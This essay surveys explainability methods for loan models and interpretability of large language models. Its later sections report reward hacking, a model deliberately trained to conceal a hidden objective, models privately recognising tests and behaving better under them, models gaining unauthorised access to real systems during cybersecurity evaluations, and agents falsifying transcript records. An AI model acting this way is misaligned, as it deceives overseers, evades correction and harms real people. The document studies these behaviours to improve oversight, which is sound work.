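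Search programs often return a change that works but isn't the smallest one that would. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call this a weak counterfactual, and the nearest one a strong counterfactual. If the figure of 5,000 is weak, the applicant learns only that exactly 5,000 more income would have worked. If it is strong, she also learns that 4,000 more would have failed. Neither kind guarantees that 6,000 more would work, because a complicated model's score may not improve steadily with income.

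### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers have devised many refinements, often because the maps looked cleaner.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that explains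 what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests.

When the network's weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Maps from two popular refinements, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. Some other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. The maps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, and people had found them convincing partly because they looked like the original image.

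However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task. Guided BackProp passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the original test therefore does not prove a method worthless, but it does show that a sensible-looking map is poor evidence that the explanation is right. Newer methods can still fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from its own SplitLRP technique stayed almost identical, with similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00, after the last three fully connected layers of a standard image network were randomised.

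### When explanations disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to an online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Benchmarks don't resolve these conflicts because they often disagree with one another too, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

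Some of this disagreement is harmless once people understand it. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to two choices: how a method fills in missing inputs, and how it treats effects that inputs have only in combination. The loan example has such a combined effect. Against the first comparison group, income alone adds 0.2 to the risk and debt alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.5. SHAP splits the extra 0.2 equally between them. A method that reported the extra 0.2 separately would give income 0.2 and debt 0.1, and would be just as correct.

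Disagreement between models is more troubling for the applicant. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and 8% had none of the three in common. The 76.8% includes pairs that differed on only one input, but even one difference can be serious. One model's explanation might cite marital status where the other's cites age or sex. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models, so each explanation may be right about its own model. Even so, the reason the applicant receives would depend on which of two equally good models the bank happened to install.

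The bank's explanations can change even if it keeps the same kind of model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give an example with annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated in lending data. If a bank retrains the same model on the same data 20 times, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

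They also proved that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can be all three of faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it places every input above or below every other. Training can produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally accurate, that relies more on the debt ratio. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one must place one of these inputs above the other, so a ranking that is both misdescribes one of the models. The proof concerns importance across many applicants, but a bank that uses such rankings to state its main reason for refusals has the same problem.

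### A question that attributions cannot answer

A large share for income does not imply that earning more would lower her risk, though someone who sees that share will probably conclude that it does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction for the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

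A model with income as its only input shows what goes wrong. Completeness fixes income's share at

$\phi = f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the comparison group}$

If the applicant's risk is 0.8 and the average is 0.3, the share is 0.5, whether the risk rises, falls or stays flat around her own income. Changing the model only for much richer people would shift the average, and so change her share, even though the predictions for her and people like her stayed the same.

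The general theorem takes the form of a test. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities, for example that the output rises with income near $x$ or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

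$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so the attribution adds nothing. The theorem requires models that can represent certain functions made of straight pieces, and ordinary neural networks can.

A result about the least favourable model might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data, using five tables, including one of credit approvals, and three collections of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and picked 20 examples. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output depended much on that input at all. They then found the true answers by moving the input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much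 better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

They recommend a more direct approach, which is to put the question to the model by changing the input and running it again. If the output cannot change by more than $L$ times the change in the input, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$

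and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials are enough for 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and for ten inputs it is roughly 20,000 trials. A bank with a small loan model can afford that easily.

Günther and colleagues found similar problems with other methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict in other cases more than the prediction alone does. This is a weak requirement, but SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients fail it for smooth functions in general. Both meet it if the functions are simple enough, for instance if the trees have limited depth. A company can also make its explanations hide an input that the model relies on.

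### Repairs since 2025

Several recent papers propose fixes for particular faults. For correlated inputs, Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which they found reduces reversals in the ranking to below 1%. However, interchangeable inputs then come out as ties, and the average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on, whereas the applicant's refusal came from one model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes a method that takes less computation, dropping the lower-ranked input of each highly correlated pair unless it is among the top ten. That shortens the list, but the choice of which input to drop still depends on the SHAP ranking that was in doubt.

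SHAP can also give a share of zero to the input that determines the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first is yes, the output is always 1. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no. For a case where both are yes, the average output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only the first is known, 1.25 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning the first input therefore raises the prediction by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second. SHAP averages these changes, so the first input's share is 0. The second input's share is 0.25, although it has no effect on the output when the first is yes.

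Their replacement, nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but sets $v(S)$ to 1 if fixing the inputs in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. The first input then gets the full share of 1. For complicated models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so the guarantee is weaker. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under the two methods on 11 datasets, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. They report essentially no correlation. That is a fair description of most of the datasets, but the average score ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small table of iris flowers. The old method may therefore do little harm on easy problems.

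Another common error is to assume that the model ignores an input because its share is near zero in a single case. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that this assumption is sound for the model as a whole if one scrambles the columns of the data and then averages the shares over many cases. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) addresses the opposite error, in which irrelevant inputs with many distinct values appear important. Its method calculates a range for each share and marks down inputs whose importance is unstable.

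For images, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds random noise to the picture many times and identifies pixels whose rating provably survives small disturbances. It then deletes the top-rated pixels and measures how far the network's confidence falls. At the level of the input image, deleting GradCAM's top-rated pixels caused the smallest fall, although GradCAM had passed the 2018 randomisation tests.

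Stability is easier to achieve than faithfulness, and the two are easily confused. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) points out that a completely unfaithful method can get the highest possible score on its stability measure. A method that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when decisions are serious, developers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. For loans, a lender could use a scorecard that adds points for each missed payment and for high debt, and refuse anyone above a certain total. The scorecard is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent the model. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple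 model is the model itself, and use approximations only because complex models are often more accurate.

The main question is therefore whether accuracy requires complexity. DARPA's programme assumed that it often does. Rudin disagrees for most noisy tables of data in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She calls data noisy when the inputs do not determine the outcome, as when two people with identical applications take out loans and only one repays.

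Her argument uses the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film *Rashomon*. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the definition as

$R = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$

where $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

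1. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, because they fit accidents of the training data.
2. Analysts respond by choosing from a more restricted class of models, and a larger fraction of that class performs about equally well.
3. If the set of good models is large, it contains not only some complicated function but also everything close to it.
4. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so at least one of those close neighbours is probably simple.

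*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler, accurate model exists. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) links the size of the Rashomon set to noise, and proves for one standard kind of regression that adding noise to the inputs makes the set a larger share of its model class.

The practical evidence comes from benchmark datasets and Rudin's own projects. In one project, her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin recalls that the power company's engineers could read the simple models and point out errors in them and in the data, after which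 accuracy rose well above what the black boxes had achieved. She lists loan decisions among the problems where complexity brings no benefit. By "simple" she means any model that fits on a sheet of paper, including small decision trees and models that add up a separate curve for each input.

This is a strong case for the bank. The theory does not guarantee that a readable model will be as accurate as the black box on any particular dataset, but the bank can train both and compare them. If the readable one is as accurate, the bank has little apparent reason to use the black box. The result of Günther and colleagues also supports using a readable model, since the models for which explanations are informative tend to be simple enough not to need them. However, a readable model's reasons may not be the only possible ones, because the Rashomon set that contains one good scorecard may contain another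 that refuses the same applicant on different grounds.

The usual objection is that none of this carries over to language, images or agents, and Rudin concedes much of it. Image recognition involves little noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate both vision and language. She makes an exception for some vision networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, reports that networks built to reason by comparison with past cases were as accurate as unconstrained ones. But these are still neural networks, too large to write out on a sheet of paper.

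Language also suggests that noise alone is not enough. The next word in a sentence is often unpredictable, yet small models are far worse at predicting it than large ones. Her argument depends on simple functions that come close to the complex ones, and nobody has found any for language.

Agents differ even more from the loan model. A coding agent writes its commands a fragment of a word at a time, and it produces each fragment from everything it has read and written so far. An attribution method could give every earlier word a share of the credit for the next fragment. An engineer who wanted to know why the agent had deleted a database would then have many thousands of shares for each of many thousands of fragments, and would still have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

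## What can be learned from inside a large model?

An engineer who wants to know why the agent deleted the database could also look inside the model. For every token (the fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes in one step), each layer of the model computes thousands of numbers called activations. If the model mistook the live database for a disposable copy, the mistake probably left a trace in its activations. Interpretability researchers look for such traces and try to work out how the model uses them. The most ambitious approach, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the whole computation, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program.

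### Superposition

The obvious first step, noting which inputs activate each neuron, often fails because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats and cars.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied a likely cause, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

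Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features, A, B and C. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

$A = (1,\, 0), \quad B = (-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad C = (-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$

When several features are active, their arrows add together. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

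| Active features | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the readings are easy to interpret, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the other two readings. When A and B are active, each has a reading of only 0.5, as if both were present at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the layer looks as if it had received nothing.

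The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active in about 1% of the cases where at least one is. If each is active half the time, the share is 57%. Most features of text are rare, so a network loses little by overlapping them. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles and interfere much less than these three.

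Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, and might conclude that the neuron had no clear meaning. The meaning is in the directions, so researchers need a way to find them.

### Probes

A researcher who already knows what she is looking for can train a probe. She collects activations from cases where the property is present and cases where it is absent, and fits a simple classifier to them:

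$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one token, $w$ is the direction the probe learns, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. In the example above, a probe for feature A would learn a direction close to (1, 0).

A probe needs only one multiplication per activation, so it can run while an agent works. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and its probes can detect it in real time.

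A probe can still learn the wrong thing. If the agent edited a test file in every training example of cheating, the probe may detect test files instead of cheating. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes are little help to a researcher who does not know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for directions without labelled examples. It turns the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

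$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$

$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions the autoencoder has learned, usually scaled to length 1. Researchers name each one by reading the texts that activate it most.

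Given enough activations from the two-neuron layer, a sparse autoencoder should find the directions of A, B and C, because using those directions lets it describe most inputs with one feature. However, it would underestimate the features' strengths. When A is active alone at strength 1, the autoencoder minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, or 0.95 when $\lambda = 0.1$. When A and B are both active, an encoder that projects onto their directions measures each at about half its strength. Later designs reduce the shrinkage, but they still have to trade accuracy against using fewer features.

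At full scale, the method finds many features that people recognise. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set that feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether such features are useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about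 half the gap with the ordinary probe.

The comparison somewhat favours probes, because the team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. But it also exposed a real weakness in detectors built on sparse autoencoders. They lose whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, while a probe works from all the activations.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how the model got from its input to its answer. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace the steps, and Anthropic researchers build them for one prompt at a time:

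1. They train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of sparse features, that imitates what the neurons compute.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Whatever the substitute gets wrong goes into the graph as an error term.
3. They freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. Features then affect one another by simple addition, and feature $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the link.
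4. They remove weak links and group features with similar meanings.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently both inferred the answer through Texas and recalled a memorised link between the two cities. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

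"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases were successes. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model drew on one earlier token and ignored another. That may be the most important question when an agent has overlooked an instruction.

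### Natural language autoencoders

Graphs and features still require an expert to interpret them. Anthropic introduced a method in May 2026 that produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to regenerate the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

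$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$

Here AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor and $z$ is the text. The idea is that if the activations can be rebuilt from the text, the text must contain much of the information in them. The researchers score the match between the rebuilt and original activations from 0 (no better than always guessing the average activations) to 1 (perfect). Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

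This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into gibberish while their scores rose, because the reconstructor could learn to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. This kept the texts readable but introduced a bias, because they had asked Opus to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbaliser thus learned from one model's guesses about another's thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that the request "leads the witness". They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the plain meaning.

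The method helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the verbaliser's texts referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is unusually good evidence because the faulty examples can be checked without relying on the verbaliser.

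The verbaliser's texts are often wrong about details. Given a passage on Korean history, it might correctly report the subject but name a source that isn't in the passage. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specifics, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check these errors against the original passage, but they cannot check claims about what the model was planning in this way.

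Another limitation is that the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so covering a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Investigators of a long agent run have to choose which parts to examine.

### Checking an explanation by intervening

An internal explanation is a claim about causes, so researchers can test it by changing the activations and predicting what the model will do. The Dallas experiment was a test of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbaliser's text at the end of the line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text so that it referred to a mouse, with "house" in place of "habit" and "cheese" in place of "carrots". They ran both versions through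 the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$, and added it to the model's activations:

$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

This result may not involve a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and applied the difference at one token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random push of the same size had less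 effect. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Interventions on a model's activations can mislead whether they succeed or fail. A strong intervention creates activations that the model might never produce by itself. In the rhyming experiment, this sometimes led to odd endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and steering worked only about half the time. A failed intervention can have several explanations. When the researchers replaced the activations outright, Opus 4.6 kept its rhyme, although the same procedure worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, or the plan may have been spread over several tokens.

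A successful intervention also tests only the claim that the researchers edited, so the explanation may still omit something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained it to respond to. Such a model may be unable to put the trigger into words, so a verbaliser built from it might leave the trigger out, and nobody would know to test for it.

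### Looking for a hidden objective

One way to test whether these methods catch what matters is to deliberately give a model a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study had supposedly found 52 biases in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted.

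Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The game showed that inside access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data. A later experiment by Bricken and colleagues added to this doubt, because automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents.

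Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game in 2026 with tools trained only on generic text. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it won if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

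That is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts, even though the model was already known to have a hidden motive. The choice of layer also mattered. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced references to reward models and, in some cases, to the Oxford study. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced references to individual biases but not to the motive behind them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. When auditors could search the documents from the model's initial training, they often found the invented study almost at once, and the autoencoders gave no benefit.

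### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It means that the model represents its situation as a test and that this can affect what it does, which does not require consciousness. Some models write that they may be in a test. In audits before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, auditors used natural language autoencoders and found signs that the models had represented their situation as a possible test without writing this down.

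In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the text for any of those tokens referred to a test. They found signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model destroys files while coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in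 seven of those 10 the model had written nothing about being tested.

A single flagged token out of 50 is enough to flag a whole transcript, so small errors add up. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of innocent transcripts. It is therefore essential to check how often the method flags ordinary use. In a separate comparison set of 50 internal coding sessions, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests.

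Nobody can directly observe whether a model "believes" it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with testing and fell when they pushed them away from it. Rewriting prompts to sound more like real requests tended to lower it. These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but not reading 26% as a probability. The method can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly written down, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

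A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for safety if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing its internal signs of test awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Altering activations can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the increase may be an artefact. Even so, a perfect score from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence about how it will behave in real use.

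### Investigating the 2026 incidents

Awareness of testing was also central to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude's beliefs about its targets matter because a model that sincerely believed they were simulated has a different fault from one that recognised them as real and carried on.

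Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the four cases. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which included the fourth. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

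Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to problems with the models' alignment. One of the alignment problems it names is motivated reasoning, or arguing one's way to a convenient conclusion. A transcript can show the argument, but it is less able to show whether the model's internal state matched it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team at Anthropic has put significant effort into them.

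The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better when tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised the test. A measure that can only compare how aware models are of being tested is unlikely to settle this, because it cannot show how much of the improvement that awareness caused.

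The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had even less to work with. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated, all on a small scale. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry (2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*) notes that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability", and concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That may overestimate the available tools, since a method that struggles beyond 10,000 tokens could have covered only fragments of what 1,200 agents did over a week.

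### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Under the new approach, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, tries to solve it directly, and measures progress by experiment. The background to this change included the disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders and the work on Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic used a fairly simple intervention to learn something important about a model it was about to release, without a full account of how the model worked. The team adds that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted by Henry), which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

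Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that real incidents are increasing. Another is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that only read text may miss more. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

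Both teams are judging which work will produce useful results soonest, and neither has shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible. A drawback of the change is that a probe for cheating is limited to the kinds of cheating its designers thought to label, whereas a complete account of the network would in principle also cover kinds they had not imagined.

OpenAI has continued one ambitious line of work by changing the models themselves. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training networks with most of the weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and a person can follow the links. This is similar to what Rudin argues for, which is building readable models in the first place. The approach has worked for simple behaviours, such as closing a piece of text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. OpenAI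 calls the project a "very ambitious bet" and accepts that it is still far from explaining the most powerful models.

### Are networks more legible than researchers thought?

While the two teams were lowering their ambitions, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the original problem might be easier than it had seemed. His 26,000-word essay drew wide attention in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, but changed his mind after returning to Inception v1 and its neuron for cats and cars. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. If so, it always had a single clear meaning, and researchers had been describing it in the wrong terms.

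One reinterpreted neuron in an old image network proves little about language models, but Goodfire has also published results on language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's results for models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in these subnetworks raised prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons seemed to have a single role, and automatically written descriptions of them predicted when they would be active. Superposition may therefore be less of an obstacle than the three-feature example suggests, at least for some neurons in some models.

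Chris Potts of Stanford University replied that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

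Cammarata and Hilton could both be right. Every neuron may be understandable even if people have understood almost none of them, and Hilton's figure measures only how much people have understood so far. Potts's objection is harder to answer. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a decision to delete a database would depend on huge numbers of them acting together, and Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His argument has nonetheless attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

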